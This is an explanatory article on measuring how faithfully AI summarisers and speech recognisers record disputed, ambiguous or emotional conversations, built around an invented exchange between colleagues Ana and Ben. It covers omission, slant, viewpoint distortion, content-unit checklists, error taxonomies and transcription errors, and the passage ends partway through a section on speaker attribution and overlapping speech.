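# Measuring the Faithfulness of AI Summaries of Disputed, Ambiguous or Emotional Conversations

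## What a faithful summary is when the speakers disagree

Automatic summarisation uses software to turn a long text into a short one. When the source is a conversation, a speech recogniser usually turns the recording into a transcript, and then a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to write from very large amounts of text, summarises the transcript. Doctors use such systems to draft notes of consultations, companies use them on complaint calls, and police forces and asylum authorities use them on interviews. *Spot the BlindSpots* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2025), a study from the contact-centre software company Observe.AI, reports that LLMs write millions of call summaries a day in contact centres alone. Supervisors use those summaries to judge whether staff followed procedure, and for many purposes the summary serves as the record of the conversation.

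An evaluator tests a summary by comparing it with the original conversation. This is fairly simple when a caller gives an address or a doctor names a dose. It is much harder when the speakers disagree about what one of them meant, or when two careful listeners would interpret the conversation differently. Such content has a *contested meaning*, and each reasonable interpretation of an utterance is a *reading* of it.

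### Ana and Ben

An invented eight-line conversation between two colleagues, Ana and Ben, contains most of the difficulties. Ana says, "You told the whole team I was unreliable" (line 1). Ben replies, "I said the deadline had been missed" (line 2), and Ana answers, "Everyone knew who you meant" (line 3). Ben says, "If it came across that way, I'm sorry" (line 4). Ana replies, "It's fine. I just don't sleep before those meetings any more" (line 5). Ben says, "Then let's leave it there" (line 6). Ana says, "I suppose" (line 7), and Ben replies, "Good, so we're agreed" (line 8).

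Summary A reads: "Ben apologised for calling Ana unreliable. Ana accepted, and both agreed the matter was closed."

Summary B reads: "Ana said Ben had told the whole team she was unreliable. Ben answered that he had said the deadline was missed. Ana replied that everyone knew who he meant. Ben said he was sorry 'if it came across that way'. Ana said it was fine and that she no longer sleeps before those meetings. Ben proposed leaving it there, Ana said 'I suppose', and Ben said they were agreed."

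Summary A changes the conversation in five places, although it looks like competent minutes. It presents Ana's accusation as fact, although Ben disputes it in line 2. It drops Ben's "if", which turns a conditional apology into a plain one. It treats Ana's "It's fine" as acceptance, although her next sentence is about losing sleep. It omits the lost sleep, which a manager or a doctor might want to know about first. Finally, its claim that "both agreed" is based on an "I suppose" and on Ben's own announcement, which Ana doesn't answer. The changes do not all favour the same person. One has Ben admitting to something he never admitted, while others close a complaint that Ana may still consider open.

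Summary B has a drawback too, because it uses seventy words to summarise a conversation of fifty. That ratio would be unacceptable for an hour's meeting, so any usable summariser has to leave out most of what people say, and the difficulty is telling which omissions matter.

### Faithfulness, factuality, omission and slant

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a summary contains only what its source conversation supports and keeps what matters in it. *Factuality* is whether a statement is true, regardless of what the conversation contains. Surveys of LLM errors make roughly this distinction. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates text that conflicts with world knowledge from text that is unfaithful to the model's input. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected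 the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article states that the regulator approved it in 2019.

The summary in that example is both unfaithful and false, but in a dispute a summary can be one without the other. If a recording of the team meeting showed Ben calling Ana unreliable, Summary A would be right about the meeting but still unfaithful to the later conversation, in which Ben did not admit to this. Summary B would be faithful even if Ben was lying in line 2, because it attributes that version to him. A summariser that has only the conversation cannot check what happened at the meeting, so it should be judged on faithfulness.

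Researchers were studying the problem before today's LLMs existed. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) credits Maynez and colleagues with the first large-scale study, which found that more than 30% of machine-written summaries contained material that contradicted the source or had no basis in it. ROUGE, a standard score that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, did not track these errors. Researchers still define faithfulness differently. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, for instance, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) call a summary faithful when it contains no invented content, and treat completeness as a separate requirement. The wider definition, which includes completeness, suits disputes better because dropping Ben's "if" misstates his position about as badly as inventing a sentence for him would.

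Summary A's first sentence contains an error that Ramnath and colleagues call *viewpoint distortion*, which means reporting as fact what a speaker only asserted. They found it in 20.8% of 192 summaries that Llama 3.3 70B wrote of chats between people and an AI assistant. They regard it as a subjective error, tolerable when little is at stake but a problem when, say, a client is talking to a bank's agent. The chats were mostly casual talk and requests for information, so the rate for real quarrels could be quite different.

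An *omission* is a content unit (a single point in the conversation that a summary may keep or lose) that the summary should contain and does not. This definition depends mostly on what the summary "should" contain, and Ramnath and colleagues concede that what is necessary depends entirely on the user. Omissions are also hard to find. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that missing information leaves no words in the summary to inspect, and that a summary with full factual support can still lack a decision, qualification or condition that the meaning needs. Ben's "if" is one such condition, and Ana's "I suppose" is one such qualification.

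*Slant* is a tilt in tone, emphasis, wording or speaker balance, and a summary can have it without containing a false statement. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues give the example of a call in which the customer is partly unhappy and partly pleased with how the problem ended. The summary is correct and complete, but it emphasizes the complaint and understates the satisfaction. News researchers study a related effect called framing, in which selective emphasis and omission shape how an event is presented. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) measured framing in news summaries by 27 models and found that LLM summaries often had higher rates of it than human-written ones.

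### How accurate sentences mislead

A third summary of the conversation might read, "Ben said he was sorry. Ana said it was fine. Ben said they were agreed." The transcript supports every sentence, and every claim is attributed to its speaker. Most readers would still conclude that the quarrel was over, because they assume a summary includes any evidence that would change their minds, and this one leaves that evidence out.

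Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, based a test for news previews (a headline and its picture) on this effect. A model writes down what a reader would understand from the preview alone, and then from the whole article. The preview counts as misleading if the difference substantially changes the apparent nature or implications of the event. In one case the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article focuses on public worry about aggressive operations against ordinary immigrants. Even Qwen3-VL-235B, the most accurate of the untuned models they tried, missed about a quarter of the misleading previews, and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B missed more than half. These were clear cases, because Li and colleagues kept only previews that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 had labelled alike.

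The comparison also works for conversations, with one complication. Li and colleagues could treat the full text of a news article as supplying a single informed interpretation. The full conversation between Ana and Ben leaves several readings open, so a summary can mislead just by ruling out one of them.

LLMs have a known tendency to do this. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey et al., 2026) studies summaries of conflicting film reviews and warns that summaries can "project a consensus that does not exist". When asked to combine the reviews themselves, GPT-5 and Qwen-14B handled disagreement reasonably well, but smaller or differently trained models did much worse. Film reviews differ from conversations, however, because critics do not reply to one another and none of them is trying to end the exchange.

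*The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), on divergent accounts of history, adds a distinction between factual contradictions and disagreements of interpretation. If one source gives 15,000 casualties and another 1,500, an average misrepresents both, and the discrepancy is worth reporting, though reporting it does not make the two figures equally credible. Ana and Ben have both types of disagreement. They disagree about whether Ben used the word "unreliable", a factual question that a recording could settle. They also disagree about whether his remark about the deadline amounted to calling her unreliable, which is a matter of interpretation that a recording might not settle. The conversation settles neither question, so a faithful summary attributes each position to its speaker without deciding between them.

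### Three sources of contested meaning

**Ambiguous wording.** Ben's "If it came across that way, I'm sorry" (line 4) has at least two reasonable readings, and the wording doesn't settle which is right. Ben may not know how the team took his remark, and *Sorry If!* (Baumann, 2021) argues that a conditional apology can be genuine when the speaker is unsure whether they did any harm. He may instead be minimising his responsibility. An article in the magazine Miller McCune describes how Zohar Kampf of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem examined 354 conditional apologies by Israeli public figures to see how they do this.

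Ben's intention may not settle what line 4 means, even if we could ask him. Elder argues in *Negotiating What Is Said in the Face of Miscommunication* that speakers can be deliberately vague, which leaves no definite proposition to recover, and that they can go along with a listener's misunderstanding. Elder therefore takes what someone has said to be the meaning that speaker and hearer jointly accept. On that view, line 4 gets a settled meaning only through Ana's response, and her "It's fine" is no clearer than the apology. Annotators can still record the problem with the scheme in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), where they label a summary sentence "ambiguous" when different interpretations of it lead to different verdicts on its faithfulness.

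A summariser that does not mark the ambiguity has to guess. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) asked linguists to check summaries of everyday dialogues by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B. Roughly 38% of the errors were "circumstantial inferences", plausible conclusions that nobody in the dialogue had stated. "Ana accepted" is a guess of this type. In one of the dialogues, two people argue over who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4 calls Johnny "their son". Ferracane and colleagues think such guesses may be reasonable in small talk, but consider it more serious to infer diabetes from a patient's talk of blood sugar. Both models are old, and the percentage may not hold for current ones.

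**Emotional speech.** The meaning of a sentence can depend on how the speaker says it. "It's fine" can be warm, flat or bitter. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, built 183 scenarios for voice agents, which are systems that act on phone calls. Most of the scenarios pair the same words with different sound. In one, a debtor says, "I can do forty dollars today. That's everything I have until Friday." The agent should process the payment if the debtor is calm, but a sobbing debtor needs a hardship review. In another, "Oh yeah, sign me up for that, sounds amazing" is a refusal if the caller is sarcastic. Summarisers that work from text can miss sarcasm even when the surrounding lines make it clear. Ferracane and colleagues cite a dialogue in which Alyssa mocks a singer's national anthem ("The best part is that she acts like she nailed it") but is summarised as liking it.

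A summary can also lose feeling that the speakers express openly. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had a model classify broadcast interviews and their summaries as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the interview's in 22% to 26% of cases, depending on the summariser. In 9% to 13% of all the interviews, the label changed from negative to neutral, which is what happens to Ana when the summary omits her lost sleep. In 7% to 9%, it changed from neutral to negative. The summarisers were GPT-3.5 and small Llama and Phi models, which are much less capable than current systems.

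In adversarial talk, such as a complaint, a negotiation or a police interview, each side may want a different record, and the speakers start shaping it as they talk. In lines 1 to 3, Ana and Ben argue over what he must answer for. Ana holds him to what the team understood, while he accepts responsibility only for the words he used. *Speaker meaning and accountability in interaction* treats such disputes as a normal part of meaning, because people hold one another accountable for what they take each other to mean.

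Researchers who study conversation call it a *formulation* when one speaker sums up the talk so far or draws a conclusion from it. Antaki, Barnes and Leudar (2005), in *Diagnostic formulations in psychotherapy*, note that a summing-up "must delete, select and rephrase", that it can be slanted, and that convention favours agreement from the other speaker. In one of their transcripts, a client wants more freedom to go sailing and walking and to meet people. The therapist recasts this as a wish to fill the day with things the client loves once the client's life is sorted out. After half a second, the client quietly says "yes".

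Ben's "Good, so we're agreed" is also a formulation. It presents an outcome and leaves Ana the awkward job of objecting. Summary A's last sentence repeats Ben's version of the outcome as though it came from a neutral observer.

### From speech to reader

A conversation passes from speech to transcript to summary to the reader's understanding, and it can lose meaning at each step.

Turning speech into text irreversibly removes the "how" of a message, according to *SpeechSense* (2026). Mangla found that the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed none of the added hesitations or repetitions in 150 calls where the speaker's voice or delivery mattered, and that it dropped 35 of 36 second voices in the background. Readers then supply their own idea of how the words were said. In *For the Record*, Deamer, Richardson and colleagues ran a survey-based experiment in which some participants read the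 transcript of a police interview and others heard the recording. The readers were more likely to think that the interviewee was nervous, aggressive and uncooperative, and that the interviewee's story was untrue. A transcript can therefore bias its readers even when its words are correct.

A model that takes in the audio directly avoids this step, but it may recognise a cue and still not act on it. The four leading systems in Mangla's tests acted on the words alone in 6% of cases where they recognised acute alarm in a voice, and in 52% of cases where they recognised a quiet state such as resignation or confusion. These systems were choosing actions rather than writing summaries, and most of the voices were synthetic. Even so, Ana's "I suppose" would most naturally express one of these quiet states.

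*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) reviews several studies and concludes that summarising involves selecting and aggregating perspectives, and that selective omission is itself a form of bias. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues list details that call summaries can lose, including very short turns such as "I don't consent", hesitations that signal doubt, and the difference between a partial fix and a full one. Human summaries have the same weakness. In *Revealing moments*, Beach and Dixson report the argument that anyone who sums up another person's account inevitably glosses, deletes and alters it. Most official records of taped police interviews involve a good deal of editing and summarising, which another article titled *For the Record* calls "a highly selective and subjective process". A fair test of an AI summary compares it with human records like these as well as with an ideal summary.

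A summary's stance can influence its readers. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages on publicly debated issues, some with an AI summary and some without. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its stance. They also had a page of search results, whereas someone who opens a personnel file two years later may have only the summary.

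In line 7, Ana says "I suppose" slowly, looking at the table. The transcript records only those two words. The summarizer could then write "both agreed", and the personnel officer who reads the summary could mark the complaint as resolved. An evaluator can catch the change from "I suppose" to "both agreed" by comparing the summary with the transcript, but needs the recording to learn how Ana said it.

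## Deciding what the summary must preserve

Evaluators need to decide what a summary should contain before they can count its omissions. In *TofuEval*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) first had annotators rate the completeness of LLM summaries of broadcast interviews and council meetings on a scale from 1 to 5. The annotators' idea of a complete summary shifted with the summaries they had just read, so the order of presentation affected the ratings. Tang and colleagues therefore had an annotator list the key points an ideal summary would include before checking each summary for them.

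### One conversation, three records

The contents of the list depend on what the reader has to do. Suppose three people need a record of Ana's conversation with Ben: an occupational health nurse passing her case to a colleague, a manager handling her complaint, and her therapist.

Many healthcare organisations use a handover format called I-PASS. *Tool: I-PASS*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists its parts: how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, a list of actions with deadlines and owners, plans for what might happen next, and a summary by the person taking over. The nurse's note would open with the lost sleep and name someone to follow it up, and it could cover the argument about the deadline in a clause.

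The manager needs that argument in full. The Housing Ombudsman's *Complaint Handling Code*, which became binding on social landlords in England in April 2024, covers residents rather than employees, but it is a useful model. Under the code, a resident's dissatisfaction can count as a complaint even if they never call it one. The landlord must set out its understanding of the complaint and the outcome the resident wants, and must ask the resident about anything unclear. Any remedy has to reflect the impact on the resident. Under this model, a record of Ana's complaint needs her accusation, Ben's answer and the impact, which is the lost sleep. It also has to note that Ana never says what outcome she wants.

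The therapist needs Ana's feelings and hesitations more than Ben's account of his own words, but feelings and hesitations are hard to put on a list. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), 20 clinicians wrote scoring criteria for AI-drafted notes in primary care, psychiatry and other fields. They named patients' emotional content and who said what among the hardest things to turn into criteria, and quarrels involve a lot of both.

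### Writing the list

Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues (2022), in *Consultation Checklists*, developed a procedure for recorded medical consultations. A clinician goes through five steps:

1. Listen to the recording and note every patient statement.
2. Arrange the notes as a list, splitting long items into smaller ones ("headache", then "1 day" beneath it).
3. Read two machine-written notes to check the list's coverage and level of detail.
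4. Mark each item critical, non-critical or irrelevant.
5. Listen again for anything important that is missing.

The list includes irrelevant facts, such as the death of a pet in a consultation about a chest infection, so that raters can judge the less relevant parts of a note fairly. Listing the facts from a ten-minute consultation took about an hour and produced 56 items on average. But shortening the list can make a note look wrong for including a true detail that the list leaves out. When three clinicians heard the recordings after marking the notes from the list alone, they changed about 4% of their verdicts, mostly from "incorrect" to "correct".

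Step 3 is risky for a disputed conversation. If recently read summaries can shift a rater's sense of what matters, they can presumably also influence the person writing the list. A fluent summary that presents the quarrel as settled might make Ana's hesitation look trivial. It is safer to finalize the items and their importance before reading any summary.

Evaluators must also decide how finely to split the content into units. *QAPyramid* (2024) quotes a common definition of the smallest unit, roughly one that needs no further splitting to be unambiguous, but argues that this definition is itself ambiguous. In Ana and Ben's case, if "Ben said sorry" and "the apology was conditional" are separate units, a summary that reads "Ben apologised" gets half the credit even though it is misleading. A qualification should therefore share a unit with whatever it qualifies.

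### Who should write it

Having the summarising model list what the summary must preserve is the cheapest option, but the model may not select what matters to the reader. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 13 models by having them summarise the same texts at lengths from 200 words down to 10 and tracking which information survived. Each model was very consistent in what it kept, but its choices matched experts' ratings of importance only weakly, with a best average correlation of 0.35 (1 would be a perfect match). The match was weak even for meetings, where the experts agreed with one another at 0.60. The newest of these models date from 2024, so current ones may do better. But if one model of any age writes both the summary and the list, whatever it overlooks can be missing from both.

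A separate model may be more useful. Shah and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write lists for the same 823 cases as their clinicians, and used each list to rank ten AI-drafted notes per case. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau (−1 for opposite order, 1 for the same order). In the last three of seven rounds, the median tau between o3's list and a clinician's was 0.42 to 0.46, compared with 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians' lists. By then the notes had improved, which made them harder for anyone to rank. An o3 list cost about 2 cents and a clinician's about $29.50. Canvas Medical, which develops the software under test, funded the study. Shah and colleagues also point out that two lists can produce the same ranking while emphasising different things, so their result does not show that o3 would have listed Ana's lost sleep.

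Readers' complaints can help decide what a summary must preserve. In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) used LLMs to turn clinicians' comments on more than 21,000 visits recorded with an AI scribe (software that drafts the note of a consultation) into 25 yes-or-no questions about one section of the note, the assessment and plan. In pairs of notes that experts had compared, the preferred note scored significantly higher on this checklist. A ten-question checklist that a model wrote without the comments showed no significant difference. But Zhou and colleagues kept only questions that apply to every visit, so their checklist cannot test whether a summary kept a particular "if". The clinicians had also taken part in the visits, so they could notice what a note left out, whereas a personnel officer who was not there when Ana spoke cannot notice that one of her sentences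 is missing.

The reader should probably define the purpose and the types of content required, and an independent expert should then list the units from the recording. Ana and Ben should each be able to add units, but not remove the other's. None of these studies tested lists written by opposing parties, so the reason for letting Ana and Ben add units is fairness rather than measured results.

### When the lists differ

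Savkov and colleagues had two clinicians write lists for the same ten mock consultations. The second clinician's lists contained 93.7% of the first's items, while the first's contained 78.3% of the second's, so they mostly agreed on the basic facts and the second added more detail. They agreed less about importance. In a consultation about a swollen elbow, one marked it critical that the patient had noticed the problem in the shower, and the other marked it irrelevant. One also wrote that there was no known family history of rheumatoid arthritis, while the other wrote that the patient was unsure. The evaluator has to check the recording to resolve that last difference, because it is about what the patient said.

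In the Pyramid method, which dates from 2004, several people write reference summaries, and a unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it (*Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*, 2019). This is reasonable when the writers have no stake in the outcome, but in a dispute it gives less weight to whatever only one side wants on record. If Ana, Ben and a manager each wrote a summary and only Ana mentioned her sleep, that unit would get the lowest weight.

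Disputed conversations need a different rule for each type of disagreement. A unit that appears on only one list should stay if the conversation contains it. When the lists disagree about what a line meant, the unit should quote the words and name the speaker, as in "Ana replied 'I suppose'", rather than say "Ana agreed" or "Ana refused". When they disagree about importance, whoever is responsible for the record should set the weights, and the evaluator should score the summaries again with the rejected weights. If a different summary then scores highest, the result depends on whose priorities are used, and the evaluator should report both sets of scores.

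Merging lists takes time. Tang and colleagues found it impractical for their 300 topics, so they used one annotator per list and supplied the written key points to let others reproduce the scores. The effort is easier to justify for a small test set of serious complaints.

### Ten types of error

Besides the list of what a summary must keep, an evaluator needs names for the errors a summary can make. DIAL-SUMMER, a February 2026 framework by Ramnath and colleagues, provides ten. Five concern the speakers and their turns (a turn is one speaker's uninterrupted contribution), and five concern the content within a turn. The examples below are invented.

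| Level | Error | What the summary does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Wrong turn sequence | Puts turns in the wrong order | "Ben said they were agreed, and Ana said, 'I suppose.'" |
| Dialogue | Missed turn | Leaves out a whole turn | No mention of line 5 |
| Dialogue | Speaker misattribution | Confuses the speakers | "Ana said she was sorry." |
| Dialogue | Speaker identity bias | Assumes a speaker's gender, race or other identity | "Ben, an older man, …" |
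| Dialogue | Viewpoint distortion | Reports as fact what a speaker only asserted | "Ben told the whole team that Ana was unreliable." |
| Within turn | Wrong linking | Connects the wrong details | "Ana said she doesn't sleep before deadlines." |
| Within turn | Changed meaning | Alters a word or phrase so that the meaning changes | "Ana said she never sleeps." |
| Within turn | Extrinsic conversation | Adds something nobody said | "Ben promised to speak to the team." |
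| Within turn | Extrinsic context | Adds an outside explanation | "Ben apologised to avoid a formal complaint." |
| Within turn | Missed conversation | Leaves out any detail | "Whole team" becomes "team" |

The first example shows why order matters. Every word in it is accurate, but it makes Ana seem to accept Ben's claim that they agreed, which she never answers in the conversation.

Ramnath and colleagues applied the scheme to their 192 chat summaries, written by Llama 3.3 70B under instructions to be faithful and concise but include all necessary details. Two annotators checked each summary for each error, and the researchers broke any ties. At least one hallucination (any of the seven errors other than viewpoint distortion and the two "missed" types) appeared in 70.3% of the summaries. Missed conversation appeared in 73.4%, a missed turn in 29.7%, and viewpoint distortion in 20.8%. Speaker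 identity bias never occurred, possibly because the speakers were named only "Human" and "Assistant".

The 73.4% figure counts the loss of any detail except greetings, so it is not a failure rate. Ramnath and colleagues call that standard unrealistic, since summaries exist to drop details. The missed-turn standard is more lenient, because a summary passes if it merely acknowledges the turn. For line 5, "Ana replied that it was fine" would pass even though it omits her lost sleep. Neither figure measures how often the summaries lost something important, which requires a list of the details that matter to a particular reader. The missed turns did tend to come from the middle of the chats, though, and Ana mentions her sleep in the middle of hers.

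### Viewpoint distortion in a dispute

Ramnath and colleagues class viewpoint distortion as neither hallucination nor incompleteness, and leave users to decide whether to count it, because they consider it subjective and tolerable when little is at stake. Their own test is strict even where few readers would care about the difference. In a chat about steak and mushrooms, if the assistant says that it is looking up a recipe, the summary "the assistant began looking up a recipe" is an error, because the summariser does not know whether the assistant did so.

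This view holds up less well for disputed talk. It is fairly easy to see whether a sentence attributes a claim to its speaker, although the problem is harder to spot in Summary A, which puts Ana's accusation inside Ben's apology. The harm from a missing attribution varies, and the stakes alone do not predict it. An employer might regard Ana's complaint as minor, but a summary that says "Ben called her unreliable" still treats the point she and Ben dispute as settled. In a far more serious case, a summary could state without attribution that the team meets on Mondays and do no harm if both sides accept that.

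A better rule is to require attribution whenever another speaker disputes a claim or the reader must decide whether it is true. The second condition matters in an asylum interview, where the applicant may be the only witness and nobody present contradicts them. Verb choice also matters, but as a question of slant, because "claimed" and "explained" are not neutral.

The distortions in the DIAL-SUMMER data clustered at the start of the summaries. People often opened a chat by explaining why they were asking, and the summariser reported the explanation as fact. A complaint also tends to open with one side's account, so a summary of it could begin by stating an accusation as fact.

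Tang and colleagues' earlier taxonomy includes a similar error, "stating opinion as fact", and always counts it as an inconsistency. In their example, a summary states as fact one speaker's opinion that airlines have forfeited the right to regulate themselves. The taxonomy's other six error types are extrinsic information, mis-referencing, reasoning error, tense or modality error, contradiction and nuanced meaning shift. DIAL-SUMMER suits quarrels better because it covers assertions about events, such as Ana's accusation, as well as opinions, and has categories for missing and reordered turns.

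The older scheme is better at catching a dropped "if". Its category for tense and modality covers words such as "can", "may" and "must". An error of this type would be a summary saying that a judge has allowed students to graduate when it was only possible that the ruling would allow it. In DIAL-SUMMER, dropping Ben's "if" could count as changed meaning or as missed conversation, although Ramnath and colleagues intend their categories not to overlap. An evaluator of disputed conversations could use DIAL-SUMMER's ten types and add an eleventh for lost conditions and hedges.

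### The list for Ana and Ben

The reader here is a personnel officer who must decide whether Ana's complaint needs action. A unit gets a weight of 3 if losing it could leave someone without help, 2 if losing it would misstate a speaker's position, and 1 if it is useful context.

| Content unit | Line | Weight | A summary keeps it if it … |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's accusation | 1 | 2 | attributes the claim to Ana |
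| Ben's denial | 2 | 2 | gives his version, that he said the deadline had been missed |
| Conditional apology | 4 | 2 | includes the condition |
| Lost sleep | 5 | 3 | connects it with the meetings |
| Proposal to end | 6 | 1 | names Ben as the one who proposed it |
| Hesitant reply | 7 | 2 | quotes "I suppose" or shows that Ana did not clearly agree |

The weights add up to 12, and a summary's coverage score is the share of that total it keeps. The accusation and the denial have equal weights so that a summary cannot score higher by favouring one speaker. "Denial" is only a label, since Ben never says "I didn't", so the summary must include his own version. Line 3 is not on the list because it supports an accusation already listed. "It's fine" is not on the list because it misleads without the sentence that follows it. Ben might well want line 8, "Good, so we're agreed", added. Under the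 rule for one-sided units, it would be added to the list as his statement, not as the outcome, probably with a weight of 1.

Shah and colleagues offer a way to test such a list. Each of their clinicians picked the best and worst of several notes for a case. A list passed only if the best note's lowest score in three runs was higher than the worst note's highest score. Just over half of the 5,797 lists passed. For Ana and Ben, someone who has not seen the weights could pick the summary they would want on file from several, and the list should score that summary highest.

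## Checking the transcript before judging the summary

The list for Ana and Ben comes from the recording, but most summarisers work from a transcript. If the transcript is wrong, a summary can match it exactly and still misreport the conversation. Suppose the speech recogniser misses "don't" in line 5, and Ana appears to say, "I just sleep before those meetings". A summariser that follows the transcript will report that Ana sleeps before meetings. She said the opposite, and her lost sleep has the highest weight on the list.

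Such an error barely changes the usual score for transcripts, the *word error rate*. This is the number of words that the recogniser replaces, drops or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Ana and Ben speak 50 words, so losing one gives an error rate of 2%, and a vendor could call the transcript 98% accurate. James Tompkinson, a linguist at the University of York, criticised the rate before a House of Lords committee in September 2025 for treating all words as the same, according to the uncorrected record of the session, the Public Services Committee's *Police transcription* (2025). An evaluator should therefore also count the errors that change a content unit.

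### Misheard words

A transcription error can go unnoticed when the misheard sentence still reads fluently. In *Tapes, transcripts and trials*, a study of police interview evidence in England and Wales, Haworth (2018) recounts two cases from earlier research. In one, a police transcript recorded a murder suspect with a strong West Indian accent as saying that he got on a train and then "shot a man to kill". He had actually said that he showed a man his ticket. In the other, a transcriber misheard "German" as "hallucinogenic" in a covert recording of a man later accused of making Ecstasy. Haworth explains that transcribers who are unsure usually make an informed guess, which their expectations can influence, and only occasionally mark the passage as unclear.

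Such errors may be uncommon in ordinary interview recordings. *For the Record*, a 2023 article by Haworth and colleagues, compares 29 recorded interviews from one police force with the official transcripts. Where the transcribers wrote out the talk in full, they mostly got the words right, but at least two errors affected important evidence. One transcript read "he met someone knew", which could mean he met someone he knew or he met someone new. A summariser would have to pick one, and a checker with only the transcript could not tell whether the choice was right.

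Accuracy can fall sharply when the transcriber is not used to the speaker's dialect. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested Philadelphia court reporters on African American English, which has its own grammar and pronunciation. The reporters had to be at least 95% accurate to be certified, but the certification tests did not cover such dialects. According to a shorter account by Jones and Kalbfeld, also called *Testifying While Black*, nine native speakers from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City read out 83 sentences taken from real speech. The 27 reporters, about a third of the city's official pool, heard each sentence twice and then had ten seconds of silence to finish writing. They told the researchers that the audio was better than they were used to in court.

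On average, the reporters got 82.9% of the words right, but only 59.5% of the sentences. In 31% of the sentences, their errors changed who did what, when or where. "He don't be in that neighborhood" became "We going to be in this neighborhood", which changes the person and removes the denial. "He a delivery man" became "he's Larry, man". Black reporters did not do significantly better than white ones. The researchers chose the sentences to test particular features of the dialect, so the error rate over a whole day's testimony could well be lower.

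Speech recognisers may make different errors from those people make. The evidence on accents from the Public Services Committee session is expert opinion rather than measurement. Tompkinson said Zoom sometimes struggles with his voice, and warned that a system could work well for some speakers but not for people from north-east England or those with English as a second language. Helen Fraser, who directs a research hub on forensic language at the University of Melbourne, said the AI transcripts she uses every day make "an awful lot of mistakes". In medicine, *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) lists racial and ethnic disparities in transcription among the known concerns about AI scribes.

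A vendor's accuracy figure may not apply to the people in the recordings, so an evaluator should measure error separately for each accent and dialect, and for speakers with speech disorders. An overall average can hide a serious failure. If nine speakers have an error rate of 4% and a tenth has 30%, the average across ten recordings of equal length is 6.6%, which might look acceptable. The researchers in the Philadelphia study similarly argued that court reporters' certification should test accuracy in the dialect they studied (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019).

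### The "lawyer dog" case

A transcript can also mislead through its punctuation, even if every word is right. In October 2015, detectives in New Orleans questioned Warren Demesme about alleged sexual offences against minors. He had waived his rights to silence and to a lawyer, but in the second interview, according to the transcript, he said "why don't you just give me a lawyer dog". "Dog", often spelled "dawg", is a slang form of address. Rankin (2017) points out in *Suspect asks for 'lawyer dog'* that the request makes sense with a comma before "dog" and is confusing without one.

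The defence argued that the detectives should have stopped the interview at that point, and asked the courts to exclude what Demesme had told them. The trial court and the appeals court refused, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017), and in October 2017 the Louisiana Supreme Court rejected a further appeal by six votes to one. The majority gave no written reasons (Associated Press, *Response to man's plea for 'lawyer dog' has internet howling*, 2017). Louisiana's courts do not require police to stop questioning when a suspect refers to a lawyer ambiguously, and Justice Scott Crichton concluded in a separate opinion that the "ambiguous and equivocal reference to a 'lawyer dog'" was not a request for counsel (*State of Louisiana v. Warren Demesme*, 2017).

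Nobody can know whether Demesme lost because of a missing comma, as people often suggest, because six justices voted against him and only one, Crichton, explained why. Crichton may also have had a second reason. His opinion quotes the condition that came before the request, "if y'all think I did it", and cites an earlier case in which "maybe I should talk to a lawyer" was not clear enough. Adding the comma would remove the ambiguity about the dog but not the one about the "if". A bill introduced in 2018 would have made both ambiguities irrelevant. It proposed that any reference to a lawyer during questioning should count as a request for one, according to Clement's digest of *SB 39* (2018).

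A summary that says Demesme "asked for a lawyer" takes a side on the question before the court, and so does one that says he "made an unclear reference to a lawyer". A faithful summary therefore has to quote his words, including the condition he attached. It should also avoid treating the punctuation as evidence, because the transcriber chose it. A checker who knows the dialect needs to hear the recording to judge that choice.

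### Speakers, overlaps and silences

Word error rate usually doesn't measure whether words are assigned to the right speaker. The software has to divide the recording by speaker, a task called *diarisation*. It might put lines 7 and 8 together under Ana's name: "I suppose. Good, so we're agreed." All the words are right, so the error rate is zero, but Ana now appears to announce the agreement herself.

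In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) tested six AI scribes on recordings of simulated consultations, adding interruptions and extra voices. Two of the scribes often failed to tell more than two speakers apart, and their notes attributed a third person's statements to the patient. Another scribe included information from an interruption in the note. Transcript quality did not predict note quality. One scribe produced an excellent transcript but a weaker note, while two others produced excellent notes despite flawed transcripts. An evaluator who scores only the transcript or only the note can therefore misjudge the other.

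When people talk at once, the transcript puts their words in sequence and may lose the quieter voice. If Ben starts line 8 before Ana has finished line 7, the recogniser might miss her "I suppose". The transcript would then show Ben proposing to leave it there and announcing that they were agreed, with no reply from Ana in between. Nothing in the text given to the summariser would show that she hesitated.

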